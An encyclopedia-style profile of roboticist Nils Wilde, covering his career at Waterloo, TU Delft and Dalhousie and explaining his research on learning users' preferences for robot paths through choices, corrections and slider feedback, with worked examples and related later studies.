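# Nils Wilde's career and research on learning user preferences for robots

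## Education, appointments and the problem Wilde works on

Nils Wilde is a roboticist and an assistant professor of computer science at Dalhousie University in Halifax, Canada. He studies how people without technical training can tell a robot how to behave. Much of his work is on active preference learning, in which a robot shows a user different ways to do a task and learns from the user's choices. He also works on planning for individual robots and fleets that must meet several goals at once, such as delivering promptly and using little energy.

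### Career

Wilde earned a BSc in 2012 and an MSc in 2016 from the Technical University of Berlin. In 2016 he began a doctorate in Electrical and Computer Engineering at the University of Waterloo, in Ontario, under the joint supervision of Dana Kulić and Stephen L. Smith, and he finished it in September 2020. He then spent about a year as a postdoctoral fellow in Waterloo's Autonomous Systems Lab. His current faculty profile, Dalhousie University's *Dr. Nils Wilde*, gives his departure date as August 2021, while an alumni page, University of Waterloo's *Nils Wilde*, gives September.

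From 2021 to 2024 Wilde was a postdoctoral researcher at Delft University of Technology (TU Delft) in the Netherlands, where he worked with Javier Alonso-Mora in the Autonomous Multi-Robots Lab. TU Delft's staff list, *People*, lists him under Learning and Autonomous Control. His research shifted in these years. Only one of the 14 papers on his TU Delft repository page, *N. Wilde*, deals with learning what a user wants. Most of the others concern fleets of robots, competing objectives, or the best places to take measurements.

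Dalhousie University's *Faculty of Computer Science 2025 Research Report* (2025) lists Wilde among seven new faculty members hired in 2024 and gives his field as robotics and autonomous systems. He belongs to two of the faculty's research clusters, one for AI and machine learning and one for human-computer interaction.

Wilde is recruiting for his own lab. On his *prospective students* page, he invites undergraduates, graduate students and postdocs to write to him even when he has no advertised opening, and offers to discuss their own project ideas. His research statement, on Dalhousie University's *Nils Wilde* page, covers ground robots, aerial robots and teams of robots. His aim is still the one he had during his doctorate, to develop methods that let inexperienced people use autonomous systems.

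Wilde does not appear to have spoken publicly about AI safety, risk or governance.

### The thesis

Wilde's doctoral thesis, *Specifying User Preferences for Autonomous Robots through Interactive Learning* (2020), set out to show how non-experts can specify complex behaviour for autonomous robots. Wilde submitted it on 2 September 2020, and Waterloo issued it on 28 September. The external examiner was Anca Dragan of the University of California, Berkeley, who had worked on the method in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017), written with Dorsa Sadigh and two others.

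Ryan Gariepy of Clearpath Robotics, a company that builds mobile robots, was also involved in the research, and Wilde thanks him for his insights into the difficulties the company's robots face in the real world. That connection probably influenced the thesis's running example, a robot that carries material around a warehouse or factory.

Six chapters present the research, and each corresponds to a paper Wilde published between 2018 and 2020. Two chapters are about helping a user revise a set of traffic rules for a robot, and one of them reports a user study in a factory setting. Two more allow for users who answer inconsistently and develop better ways of picking the next question, including a method that uses regret, a measure of how much worse a path is than the best one. The last two cover how the robot moves, such as how much speed a user would give up for smoothness, and users who correct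 a robot's path instead of choosing between two. Wilde ends by sketching a combined system in which a user could choose a path, correct one, or change the rules at any point.

*Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) cites three of Wilde's papers: the first paper on learning through interaction, the user study and the work on corrections.

### Collaborators

Kulić and Smith shaped the doctoral work together. Together they wrote five papers with Wilde between 2018 and 2020, all on learning from a user's choices or corrections. Smith has remained a regular co-author since Wilde left Waterloo, on subjects ranging from vehicle routing to which robot in a team a human operator should help next. Alexandru Blidaru worked with Wilde on the user studies and co-wrote the paper that reports them.

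In 2021, Wilde and Smith worked with two researchers from outside Waterloo, Dorsa Sadigh and Erdem Bıyık, on a study of scale feedback, in which users set a slider to show how strongly they prefer one path to another. Sadigh and Bıyık both work on learning reward functions from people, and Sadigh was first author of the 2017 paper with Dragan.

Wilde worked on planning with different collaborators. Alexander Botros, who shared an office with him at Waterloo, led work on planners that build a robot's motion from short pre-computed pieces. Botros later led work on finding a small set of solutions that represents all the reasonable compromises between competing objectives. Armin Sadeghi also worked on finding such sets, on teams of robots that monitor an environment, and on fleets that serve requests as they come in.

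Shamak Dutta worked with Wilde mainly on choosing which sensors to use and where a robot should take readings, so that a limited number of readings gives the best estimate of something like a map of soil or temperature. Dutta has since moved closer to Wilde's other interests. *Efficient Multi-Objective Planning with Weighted Maximization using Large Neighbourhood Search* (Kalavadia, Dutta and colleagues, 2026), a Waterloo paper with Smith as last author, speeds up a planning method that Wilde, Smith and Alonso-Mora published in 2024.

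On an older web page, *Dr. Javier Alonso-Mora, Assistant Professor*, Alonso-Mora says his main interest is the navigation, motion planning and control of mobile robots, especially those that move among other robots and people. He also works on vehicle routing and on assigning tasks to robots. According to AMS Institute's *Javier Alonso-Mora*, he leads the Delft lab as an associate professor and co-founded The Routing Company.

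### Knowing what one likes without being able to write it down

Wilde's doctoral research starts from the difference between recognising a good path and describing one, where a path is the route or motion a robot follows to carry out a task. For example, a warehouse manager may want a robot that carries parts to avoid the area where people pack boxes, unless the way round is very long. Few managers could give a figure for how long is too long, but most could say at once which of two routes they prefer if they saw both on a map with their travel times.

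Roboticists usually give a planning program the description it needs as a cost function, a formula that scores each path, with lower scores being better. The score depends on features, which are measurable properties of a path, such as its duration or whether it enters the packing area. Each feature has a weight, a number that represents how much the feature matters to the user. The planner multiplies each feature by its weight, adds up the results, and looks for the path with the lowest total. Many researchers instead use a reward function, which works the same way except that higher scores are better.

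In Wilde's version the cost of a path combines travel time with a weighted term for each rule that the path breaks. With a single rule, it comes to this:

cost = travel time in seconds + w × (1 if the path enters the packing area, otherwise 0)

The weight w is then the number of seconds of detour that the manager would accept to keep the robot out. The manager's choices between paths can narrow down this number without anyone asking for it directly. Suppose the robot offers a path through the area that takes 40 seconds and a path around it that takes 60. If the manager picks the path through, w must be less than the 20-second difference. On another trip, going around adds only 10 seconds and the manager prefers it, so w must be more than 10. Together, the two choices show that w is between 10 and 20.

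Each of those questions is called a query, and it usually asks the user to compare two paths. The example also shows why the robot's choice of queries matters. After the first answer, asking about two paths that differ by 30 seconds would waste the manager's time, because every weight below 20 gives the same answer. Asking about a difference of 10 seconds cuts the remaining range in half. The word "active" in active preference learning means that the robot chooses its queries in this way.

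The robot also does not always need to determine the exact weight. If no trip in this warehouse involves a detour of 10 to 20 seconds, every weight in that range leads to the same paths, so asking more questions to narrow the weight within that range would not improve them. Wilde's later methods for choosing queries make heavy use of this fact.

Unlike the manager in the example, real users hesitate, click carelessly, or have something in mind that the cost function leaves out. If the robot treats every answer as certain, one mistaken answer can permanently rule out the true weight. Wilde's first algorithm assumed a user who always answers in line with the cost function. He then replaced this assumption with a probabilistic model, in which an answer makes some weights more likely and others less likely but need not exclude any.

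### Choosing, demonstrating and writing the formula by hand

The manager could also type in a value for w. In reinforcement learning, where a robot learns whatever behaviour earns the highest total reward, an expert commonly designs the reward function by hand in the same way. Wilde objects that this usually takes a high level of expertise and that the choice of function has a large effect on the resulting behaviour. In the warehouse, a robot with w = 5 cuts through the packing area whenever that saves more than five seconds, while a robot with w = 500 accepts an eight-minute detour to avoid the area. Neither value looks wrong by itself, and with a dozen rules, each with its own weight, a manager would have little hope of predicting how the robot will behave.

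A person can also teach a robot by demonstration, without specifying any numbers. They steer the robot by remote control, move its arm by hand, or draw the desired path on a screen. The robot may then copy what it was shown, which is called imitation learning, or infer the reward function the person seems to have had in mind, which is called inverse reinforcement learning. Inverse reinforcement learning is closely related to Wilde's approach, since it also usually assumes a weighted sum of features and tries to recover the weights. But a person giving a demonstration must be able to produce a good path, which is very hard for some robots and tasks, whereas choosing between two finished paths requires only a preference. A demonstration can also be worse than the person intended, and the robot then learns from the flaw.

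Choosing between two options is easy, but the answer carries at most one bit of information, whereas a demonstration shows what the person wanted at every point along the way. A preference learner therefore has to ask repeatedly, and if the queries are badly chosen, the user can lose patience before the robot has learned much. For this practical reason, Wilde and others have put much effort into query selection. The slider in scale feedback is another attempt to get more information from each answer.

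Choosing between paths can also frustrate users. When the robot offers two paths that the user dislikes about equally, it learns little from the choice about what the user would have liked. Some participants in Wilde's user study said they would have liked to tell the robot directly what was wrong with a path, or to fix it themselves. Wilde addressed this in his work on corrections, where the user redraws part of a path. The result has to be better than the robot's proposal but need not be the best possible. Wilde concedes that correcting a path may be harder for the user than choosing one.

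In all these methods except plain copying, the weights can only express preferences about features in the formula. If the manager dislikes a route because it passes a door that people often open without looking, and no feature represents the door, then no set of weights will capture the objection, however many queries the robot asks. In much of the research on reward learning, the designers fix the features in advance. In his doctoral work, Wilde gave part of that job to the user, who draws roads, speed limits and areas to avoid on a map of the building. Each rule on the map becomes a feature, and the robot uses queries to learn how much the user minds when it breaks that rule.

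## Revising a user's traffic rules for factory robots

Factories that use mobile robots usually rely on trained staff to write the robots' traffic rules. *Learning User Preferences in Robot Motion Planning Through Interaction* (Wilde, Kulic and Smith, 2018) proposed a method for users without that training. After a user draws the rules, the robot uses queries to learn which ones it may break and how much time it must save by doing so. The 2018 version handled a single trip between two points. *Improving user specifications for robot behavior through active preference learning* (Wilde, Blidaru and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to many trips and tested it in a user study.

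The queries are necessary because users can't easily see on a map how much a rule will delay the robots. An area to avoid may look harmless when the user draws it but add a minute to every delivery. Wilde expected people to relax some of their rules once they saw the resulting delays.

### How a drawing becomes a cost function

Users can draw one-way and two-way roads, reduced-speed zones and areas to avoid. The robot's planner represents the building as a network of points joined by short links, or edges, each with a known travel time. Each rule adds a weight to the edges it covers. In an area to avoid, every edge carries a penalty. In a speed zone, the planner keeps a slow and a fast version of each edge and penalises the fast one. A one-way road carries a reward for driving with the traffic and a penalty for driving against it, so a two-way road needs four weights.

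The cost of a path P is then

C(P) = φ(P)·w + t(P)

where t(P) is the travel time and φ(P)·w is the weighted sum of the features. Here w is the list of weights, and φ(P) lists how many edges the path uses under each weight. The weights are in seconds, as in the packing-area example. That example charged the robot once for entering the area, but this formula charges for each edge, so driving the length of an area costs more than clipping its corner.

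The robot starts by treating every rule as nearly absolute. It sets each penalty to the total travel time of all the edges on the map, so any detour is better than breaking a rule. The rewards for using roads always stay slightly below the travel time of an edge, because otherwise the robot could keep gaining by driving in circles.

### What each choice tells the robot

Suppose a user has drawn a single area to avoid, with a penalty of w seconds per edge. Path A goes around the area and takes 60 seconds. Path B takes 40 seconds and crosses three of the area's edges. If the user chooses B, then B cannot cost more than A:

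3w + 40 ≤ 60

So w is at most about 6.7 seconds per edge. If the user chooses A instead, w is at least 6.7.

Suppose the user chose B. The robot now offers path C, which takes 50 seconds and crosses one edge. If the user prefers C to B, then 50 + w ≤ 40 + 3w, so w is at least 5. C has the lowest total of the three paths for every weight between 5 and 6.7. If the user stays with B, w is at most 5 and B has the lowest total. If there are no other paths, the robot can stop asking after either answer.

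With many rules, choosing B over A gives the inequality

(φ(B) − φ(A))·w ≤ t(A) − t(B)

Each inequality of this kind cuts the set of possible weights along a flat boundary, and the robot discards everything on one side. But one answer may constrain only a combination of several weights. If path B also crossed two edges of a second area, with penalty v, choosing B would mean that 3w + 2v is at most 20. Rejecting B would mean that 3w + 2v is at least 20, and the robot could not tell which area the user cared about. Some participants in the study described this problem, saying they had rejected paths that broke a major and a minor rule together, although they would have let the robot break the minor one.

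For a single trip, the process must end if the user always answers in line with the cost function. The robot offers a new path only if some of the remaining weights make that path the best one. It then discards the weights that made the rejected path the best, so it never offers that path again. The map has only finitely many paths between two points, so eventually all the remaining weights lead to the same path and the robot can stop.

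The number of possible paths can grow exponentially with the size of the map, so this argument alone does not show that the process will be short. But in Wilde's simulations on the layouts of real industrial facilities, runs with 5 to 20 rules ended after an average of 4 to 12 queries.

### Choosing the next path and the next trip

The weights that fit all the user's answers so far form a shape with flat sides and corners. To find a new path, the robot searches from corner to corner until it reaches one whose best path the user has not yet seen. Wilde tried starting this search from the weights that produced the user's current favourite path, and also from the corner where the weights are smallest overall. Starting from the smallest weights means assuming that the user cares about the rules as little as their answers allow, which tends to produce fast paths. After two queries, the small-weight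 search had found the better path in 27% of simulated trials and the other search in 10%, with the rest tied. Wilde and colleagues therefore used the small-weight search in the user study.

The robot shows the user a new path next to their current favourite, and the path they choose becomes the favourite for the next query about that trip. The robot therefore always has an acceptable path to drive while it learns.

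When there are many trips, the robot also has to choose which one to ask about. For each trip, it finds the next alternative path and calculates how much time that path would save over the current favourite, then asks about the trip with the largest saving. Early queries therefore tend to show two very different paths, and later ones more similar paths. Finding each new alternative took between 22 and 54 seconds on average in Wilde's single-trip simulations, so in the user study the robot compared only five randomly chosen trips before each query.

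A user's answer about one trip also affects the others because the same weights apply everywhere. This saves queries, but the robot may change its path on a trip the user was never asked about, and the new path may be slower. For example, a user who cares a lot about roads and little about an area to avoid may prefer a longer path that follows a road through the area.

### What happened when people used it

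Wilde and colleagues recruited 31 participants; 21 were new to the system and 10 had used it once before. In sessions of about an hour, participants practised on a small map and then drew rules for a simulated facility based on a real layout, with loading docks, storage, an assembly line and areas with many pedestrians. The robot had to be able to reach every area except the staff break rooms, and it could never cross the assembly line. Participants knew that the robot could already avoid obstacles and that they could draw any number of rules. They drew between 10 and 38 each, and 21 on average.

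Each participant then answered up to 20 queries. The screen showed both paths on the map, with their travel times and the penalty rules each one broke. Thirty of the 31 participants accepted at least one alternative, and on average they chose the alternative in 44% of queries. For 62% of the trips shown, participants at some point preferred another path to the one that followed all their rules.

Wilde and colleagues measured the effect on speed by dividing the average travel time under a participant's rules by the average travel time with no rules. For the trips in the scenario, the mean ratio fell from 1.81 under the original rules to 1.55 under the revised ones. The revisions cut travel times by about 14% and removed about a third of the delay that the rules had caused.

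The participants whose rules had slowed the robot most gained the most. The standard deviation of the time ratio fell from 0.43 to 0.22, so the participants' revised rules differed much less in their effect on speed. Wilde and colleagues also report a correlation of −0.88 between a participant's initial ratio and the change in it, but this adds little, because with these standard deviations the correlation would be about −0.89 even if the initial and final ratios were unrelated.

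New users improved more than repeat users, whose original rules were less likely to cause very long delays. Repeat users may therefore have already learned, in one earlier session, some of what people learn from the queries, but the study did not randomly assign people to the two groups.

Participants gave the system a mean score of 69 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire. The median was 75, which matches the average that earlier research found for graphical interfaces, so the system seems about as easy to use as ordinary software. Participants also rated how well they had specified the robot's behaviour. Although the revision made the robot faster, their average ratings stayed between 7.5 and 7.9 out of 10 throughout the session.

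### How much the study shows

Some of the time saving comes from the method itself, because the penalties start at their maximum and can only come down, and the robot asks first about the alternatives that save the most time. Travel times would probably have fallen even if participants had answered at random. The participants' choices are better evidence than the shorter travel times that they wanted the changes, since they could see which rules each path broke and rejected the alternative more often than they accepted it. Wilde and colleagues also calculated the final paths cautiously, using the highest weights consistent with the answers, which kept the robot as close as possible to the original rules.

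The study compared each person's specification before and after the queries, with no control group. It therefore can't show whether the queries work better than a simpler method, such as displaying the travel times and letting people redraw their rules. Almost half the participants said they wanted to change their rules during the learning process, so that comparison would have been useful.

The participants also differed from the people who would use such a system at work. Twenty-four were affiliated with Waterloo's engineering faculty, and 22 had completed or were pursuing graduate studies. Wilde and colleagues planned an online version of the study to reach people who work in industrial facilities.

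The extra speed came with less predictability, which Wilde and colleagues measured using entropy. Entropy at a point on the map is high if several onward moves are about equally good and low if one is clearly best. They divided the total entropy under a participant's rules by the total with no rules. The average ratio rose from 0.881 to 0.914, so the rules removed about 12% of the entropy at first and about 9% later. The change is small, but it matters in a building where people need to guess where a robot will go next. The measure is indirect because it is calculated from the map, not from the responses of people watching the robot.

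Four of the 31 participants gave answers that no set of weights could explain. The true number of inconsistent participants may be higher, because the robot can detect a mistake only if it contradicts another answer. Wilde's next algorithms allow for such users.

Participants judged the paths on an overhead map, and newer research suggests the display can affect people's answers. De Heuvel, Marta and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback*, showed 31 people a simulated robot driving near a person. Each participant answered the same 25 queries in virtual reality, on overhead video, and on video from the person's point of view. The consistency of their answers differed significantly between displays, and so did the behaviour the robot learned from them. Participants felt more confident in their judgments in virtual reality than with either video.

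De Heuvel and colleagues' results raise the possibility that a manager who accepts a shortcut on a map would object to it when standing beside the robot. The results may not carry over directly to Wilde's system, because the study did not test traffic rules or show people a list of broken rules. A map also shows a whole trip at once and lets people reject a dangerous path before a real robot drives it.

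### Letting the user redraw the path

In *Learning User Preferences from Corrections on State Lattices*, Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020) developed a method to spare users from choosing between two paths they dislike. The robot shows one path, and the user corrects it by redrawing a section or marking points the robot should pass through. The user does not have to draw any rules beforehand. If the user has no correction, the robot stops asking about that trip.

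The robot assumes that a corrected path has a lower cost than the path it proposed, so each correction gives an inequality, just as a choice does. Without rules on the map, the robot has no ready-made features to weight, so it divides the map into small square cells and gives each cell its own weight. A weight of 1 is neutral, a higher weight makes the robot less likely to drive through the cell, and a lower weight makes it more likely. The robot also learns weights for types of movement, such as left turns, that apply everywhere on the map.

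A few corrections can't determine thousands of weights. If a user redraws a path to avoid a loading area, the robot could satisfy the inequality by penalising only the cells on its original path, and then propose a path one cell to the side. To prevent this, it looks for cell weights that satisfy every correction while making the following total, plus a similar term for the movement weights, as small as possible:

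λ × Σ(wᵢ − wⱼ)² + (1 − λ) × Σ(wᵢ − 1)²

The first sum covers pairs of neighbouring cells and is small when neighbours have similar weights, so a penalty spreads to the surrounding area. The second sum covers all cells and keeps their weights close to neutral unless the corrections require otherwise. The number λ sets the balance between the two.

Wilde and colleagues tested the method on a map of the Waterloo campus with 2,752 cells. After up to 20 corrections on five practice trips, the typical path on those trips was 9% worse than the best one with λ = 0, which turns off the spreading, and 1% worse with λ = 0.5. On trips the robot had not practised, λ = 0.5 was not clearly better than λ = 0. Setting λ to 0.99 gave worse results on both kinds of trip because the robot overestimated the size of the areas the user cared about.

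They also compared the method with a simple rule that doubles the weights of the cells a correction removes from the path and halves the weights of those it adds. With ten practice trips, the simple rule had a median error of 41% on new trips, compared with 7% for the full method. Corrections that improved a path without making it the best possible worked nearly as well as perfect ones.

All of these corrections came from simulated users whose changes always improved the path. The results show that the robot can learn from good corrections, but they can't show whether people find it easy to make corrections or feel less frustrated. Wilde's thesis also sketches a combined system in which the robot could propose a new rule, for the user to accept or reject, when the existing rules cannot explain a correction.

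### Choosing a robot's basic motions

With Alexander Botros, Wilde also used what a robot learns about a person to choose the motions for a lattice planner. This kind of planner builds paths from pre-computed motions, such as a gentle left turn at a certain speed. With fewer motions, it works faster but produces worse paths.

Their method first estimates from demonstrations how a person weighs travel time against hard acceleration and sharp turns. It then picks a limited number of motions that keep the largest gap between the robot's paths and the paths that person would consider best as small as possible.

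Wilde and Botros simulated aggressive, moderate and cautious drivers, with three demonstrations for each. Cutting the set from as many as 672 motions to 100 made planning at least ten times faster in the median case. Across the set sizes they tried, the cost of paths on the practice trips averaged 34% above the optimum, though the median was only 13% above. Small sets worsened the aggressive driver's paths the most. With only 25 motions, the cost of those paths averaged about 2.2 times the optimum, while the cautious driver's stayed within about 10% of it.

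## Choosing what to ask the user

The algorithm behind the factory study could not recover from a mistaken answer because it discarded all weights that conflicted with that answer. In *Bayesian Active Learning for Collaborative Task Specification Using Equivalence Regions* (2019), Wilde, Kulić and Smith had the robot lower the probability of those weights instead. Two later papers changed how the robot picks its queries and how much a user can say in one answer.

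### Keeping probabilities over paths

An equivalence region is a set of weights that all make the same path optimal. In the earlier example, path A (60 seconds) goes around the area, B (40 seconds) crosses three of its edges and C (50 seconds) crosses one. B is best if the penalty w is below 5 seconds per edge, C is best between 5 and 10, and A is best above 10. The robot only needs to find out which of these three regions contains the user's weight.

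After each answer, the robot multiplies each region's probability by a factor, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The user is assumed to answer in line with their own cost function with probability p. The factor is p if all the weights in the region agree with the answer, 1 − p if they all disagree, and 1/2 if only some agree.

Suppose p is 0.9, the three regions start out equally likely, and the user picks B over A. That answer is consistent with every weight below 6.7, which falls inside C's region. The probabilities become 60% for B, 33% for C and 7% for A. If the user then picks C over B, C rises to 71%, and A and B have 14% each. The old algorithm would have excluded A after the first answer, but here A is still possible.

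As in the factory study, the robot shows each new path next to the user's current favourite. It chooses the new path for which the user's answer will, on average, remove the most probability, summed over all the regions before rescaling.

Volume removal, a 2017 method by Sadigh and colleagues, applies a similar rule to the weights themselves. Equivalence regions vary greatly in size, so an answer can make a large share of the weights unlikely but barely change which paths the user might prefer.

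### When the method finds the right path

Wilde and colleagues proved that, as the number of answers grows without limit, the robot's best estimate almost surely ends up in the region that contains the user's true weights. The proof assumes that, for every pair of paths, the user answers in line with the cost function more than half the time. The robot's estimate of p must also be above one half, but it need not be correct.

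The robot also needs an unlimited supply of useful queries for every wrong region. Each of these queries must compare the user's best path with another path, and the correct answer must count against that region. Wilde and colleagues showed that their method of choosing queries meets this requirement.

The result does not guarantee speed, and it assumes that mistakes are random. A user who dislikes a path for a reason the features don't capture may give the same "wrong" answer every time, which would violate the first assumption.

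The proof also assumes a complete list of regions, but the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of rules. In practice, the robot samples weights and works with the regions it finds. If the sample misses the user's region, more queries will not help.

Wilde and colleagues tested the method on three sets of rules, each with 26 to 52 constraints, that participants had drawn for a real industrial facility. They simulated the users' answers. Within 30 queries, the new method settled on the right region in 70% of trials, compared with 40% for volume removal, even though the simulated mistakes followed volume removal's own error model. When users answered wrongly one time in five, the figures were 42% and 20%. Misjudging the user's accuracy by 0.1 made little difference.

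### Asking where a wrong guess would cost most

Removing equivalence regions can be slow, because in some problems every available query affects only a few of them. The method also takes no account of how much worse one path is than another. Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, therefore based the choice of query on regret:

r(wP, wQ) = c(P, wQ) / c*(wQ)

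Here P is the optimal path for the weights wP, c(P, wQ) is the cost of that path under the weights wQ, and c*(wQ) is the lowest cost of any path under wQ. A regret of 1 means P is optimal under both sets of weights.

If A and B are the only paths, a robot that estimates w as 10 takes A. If w is actually 2, A costs 60 and B costs 46, so A has a regret of 60/46, or about 1.30. A robot that estimates w as 2 takes B. If w is actually 10, B costs 70 and A costs 60, so B has a regret of 70/60, or about 1.17. Weights of 10 and 20 both lead to A, so confusing them does no harm on this trip.

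The robot doesn't know which of two candidate weights is right, so it adds the regret in both directions. It then multiplies the sum by the probability of each weight given the answers so far:

R = Pr(wP) × Pr(wQ) × [r(wP, wQ) + r(wQ, wP)]

A pair scores highly if both weights are plausible and mistaking one for the other would be expensive. The procedure is then:

1. The robot draws a set of weights at random and finds the optimal path for each.
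2. It calculates R for every pair of weights and shows the user the two paths from the highest-scoring pair.
3. The user picks a path. The robot multiplies the probability of each weight by p if the weight agrees with the choice and by 1 − p if it doesn't. The simulations used p = 0.85.
4. The robot repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has used all its queries.
5. It averages the weights according to their probabilities and returns the optimal path for that average.

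Under this formula, two weights that lead to the same path still have a summed regret of 2, so a robot that followed it literally might choose two very likely weights and show the user the same path twice. The paper's driving simulations used a version of the formula for rewards in which such pairs score zero.

Wilde and colleagues describe regret as a heuristic, and they give no convergence proof for it. They compared it with the method of Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), who had found a case where volume removal fails. Bıyık's robot asks the query that most reduces its expected entropy, which here means its uncertainty about the weights:

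H(w) − E[H(w | answer)]

Another name for this reduction is information gain. It favours queries whose answers the robot can't predict but the user can give easily. Wilde objects that it still measures uncertainty about weights, even though very different weights can produce the same behaviour. In a driving example, the paths for 3,000 random weights fell into a few distinct levels of quality, although the weights were spread evenly.

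### Results with simulated users

The choice between the two methods depends partly on how one measures success. Earlier researchers had looked at the angle between the learned weights and the true ones, which Wilde and colleagues turned into a weight error. They preferred a path error, based on cost:

weight error = ½ × (1 − cosine of the angle between learned and true weights)

path error = c(learned path, true weights) / c*(true weights) − 1

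If the true w is 10 and the robot learns 20, it has some weight error but no path error. If it learns 2, the path error is 70/60 − 1, or about 17%. Both measures require the true weights, so researchers can calculate them only for simulated users.

Wilde and colleagues compared regret and entropy as ways to choose queries in three simulations, with 10 queries per trial. In one simulation, Driver, a car shares a three-lane road with another vehicle, and four features describe the car's path. Entropy produced a smaller weight error in Driver. The two methods nearly tied on path error, with regret ahead between the second and eighth queries and entropy slightly ahead at the end.

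Regret had a clearer advantage in the larger problems. In Extended Driver, which adds features such as acceleration and distance travelled, entropy led at first but improved little after the sixth query, and its median path error ended at about 5%. With regret, the median was close to zero by the eighth query.

Mobile uses a robot on a map with 18 marked areas, so it has 19 weights, one for each area and one for time. Regret found the best path in nearly every trial after five queries. Entropy reached a median error of zero at the eighth query, but its mean error was still about 15%. The robot had only 5 to 32 candidate paths for each trip, so finding the best one in five queries is less remarkable.

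Regret queries were also easier to answer. On Driver, the simulated user's mean probability of answering correctly was 0.94 with regret and 0.84 with entropy. On Extended Driver the figures were 0.96 and 0.92, and on Mobile both were 0.99. But the simulated users made fewer mistakes when two paths differed more in cost, and regret queries tend to use such pairs. Real people may hesitate even when the costs are very different, for example if one path is faster and the other is safer.

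Wilde and colleagues then tested which error better predicts how the robot will behave in a new situation. They moved the other car in Driver to create five test cases. Path error in the original case had a correlation of 0.92 with path error in the test cases, while the correlation for weight error was 0.28. On Extended Driver the correlations were 0.80 and 0.27.

In Mobile, neither error predicted performance on other trips. The penalty for a marked area matters only on trips where the robot might cross it, whereas a driving feature such as speed matters on every trip. This is a serious limitation in Wilde's own factory setting, where most features are local. A robot that has learned the best path for one delivery may have learned little that applies to the next, so it also needs to choose its practice trips well.

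### Saying how much with a slider

In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021), Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues used a slider from −1 to 1, with a strong preference at either end and no preference in the middle.

The model assumes that the slider position is proportional to the difference in reward between the two paths, up to a point where the user pushes the slider all the way to one end. That point is a fraction α of the largest difference in reward between any two paths. Some people push the slider to the end readily and others rarely do, so the robot learns α along with the weights.

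Suppose the robot knows that a user moves the slider to the end for a difference of 30 seconds or more. The user compares A and B and sets it halfway towards B. A must then cost 15 seconds more than B:

60 − (40 + 3w) = 15

So w is about 1.7 seconds per edge. A choice of B would have shown only that w is at most 6.7. If the answer depends on several weights, the slider gives an equation linking them, while a choice gives only an inequality. Wilde and colleagues proved that, for users who make no errors, the worst mistake the robot could still make is never larger with slider answers than with choices on the same queries.

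To allow for errors, the model adds random noise from a normal distribution to the ideal slider position and rounds the result to the nearest step. For each combination of weights and α, the robot works out where the slider should have been and how likely the noise is to have moved it to where the user put it. Combinations that explain the answer well become more probable. The slider has 21 positions with steps of 0.1 and three with steps of 1. Wilde and colleagues used the three-position version, which is the same as a choice with an "about equal" option, as their comparison.

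They simulated 284 users in a driving problem with 10 features and 20 queries. The slider improved the results whether the robot chose its queries by information gain, by regret or at random. The cosine between the learned and true weights rose from 0.77 to 0.86 with information gain and from 0.67 to 0.76 with regret. The learned path's share of the best possible reward rose from about 97% to 100% with both methods.

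These simulations were also a second comparison of regret with information gain, this time with Bıyık as a co-author. Choosing questions by regret gave less accurate weights but equally good paths. With the slider, its paths earned 96% of the best reward after five queries, against 92% for information gain. When the noise was low, however, it predicted users' answers to random queries less well than random questioning did, because it learns little about paths far from the best. Regret therefore suits a robot that has to act on a user's preferences better than one that has to predict the user's opinion of any path.

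### What users made of the slider

Wilde and colleagues tested the slider in two online experiments with 18 and 14 people, who watched videos of a robot arm serving a drink. Participants answered 10 queries for each method, considering factors such as the choice of drink, the robot's speed and whether it moved the drink over a pan. They then gave 10 more slider answers, which the researchers used to check the robot's predictions.

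The slider led to better predictions in both experiments. In the second, where information gain chose the queries, the mean log-likelihood of the 10 extra answers was −28.8 with the slider and −46.0 with three-way choices (closer to zero is better). If these are natural logarithms, guessing evenly among the 21 positions would score about −30, so the slider model predicted exact positions only slightly better than guessing.

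The choice model may have scored much lower partly because it had to predict slider answers, and three-way choices reveal little about how far a person tends to move a slider. Wilde and colleagues checked for such a bias by repeating the analysis of the first experiment with a mixture of slider answers and choices, and the slider still did better.

Participants noticed less difference. In the second experiment, they rated the final path an average of 4.5 out of 5 with the slider and 4.2 with choices, a difference that was not statistically significant. They found choices easier, rating them 4.6 against 3.6 for the slider in the second experiment and 4.5 against 3.8 in the first. They did not find the slider more expressive. Wilde and colleagues suggest that 10 queries of either kind were enough for such a simple task.

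Neither experiment used regret to choose the queries, so its advantages in the 2020 and 2021 papers rest on simulated users.

### Query selection since 2021

Several papers from 2026 use information gain instead of regret to choose queries. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) does this for larger reward models. In *CRED*, Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026) mention maximum regret as an alternative but choose information gain because it directly measures the expected drop in uncertainty. They did not test the two against each other.

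CRED builds queries in a similar way to Wilde's 2020 method. The robot samples plausible weights, finds the best path for each and compares the paths in pairs. It also changes the simulated surroundings, for example by turning a grass route into gravel, to find a query that reveals more. This could help with the problem in Mobile, where the robot learned little from one trip about others. In a study with 25 people, six navigation queries produced rewards whose median correlation with the intended ones was 0.78, compared with 0.57 and 0.38 for two other methods.

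*Improving through Interaction* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2026) found a weakness in information gain that fits Wilde's results. In simulations, information gain learned preferences well with 4 or 8 features but fell behind with 16 or 32. The 14 participants in a user study liked it least of three methods. Dennler and colleagues point out that as the robot learns, information gain keeps comparing paths that the robot rates about equally, and both may be poor, so users see no improvement. Regret might avoid this because it shows only paths that are best for some plausible weights, but the study did not include regret.

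In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) direct queries at features that a person's earlier demonstrations left unclear, and tell the person which features to focus on. They too use information gain and do not compare it with regret. In simulations, the targeted queries gave 13% more reward than standard ones after five questions. In their study with 12 people, this guidance made queries easier to answer, though some participants disliked having to concentrate on one feature.

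The slider has had a more direct influence. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) credits 2021 work on scaled preferences, apparently Wilde's, with outperforming plain choices. Other researchers want the same information without the extra effort. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) estimates how strong a preference is from how long a person takes to choose. Kaufmann's *ResponseRank* (2025) uses both response times and agreement between different people. Because these signals are noisy, the method uses them only to rank answers by strength of preference.

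## Research at Delft and Dalhousie since 2021

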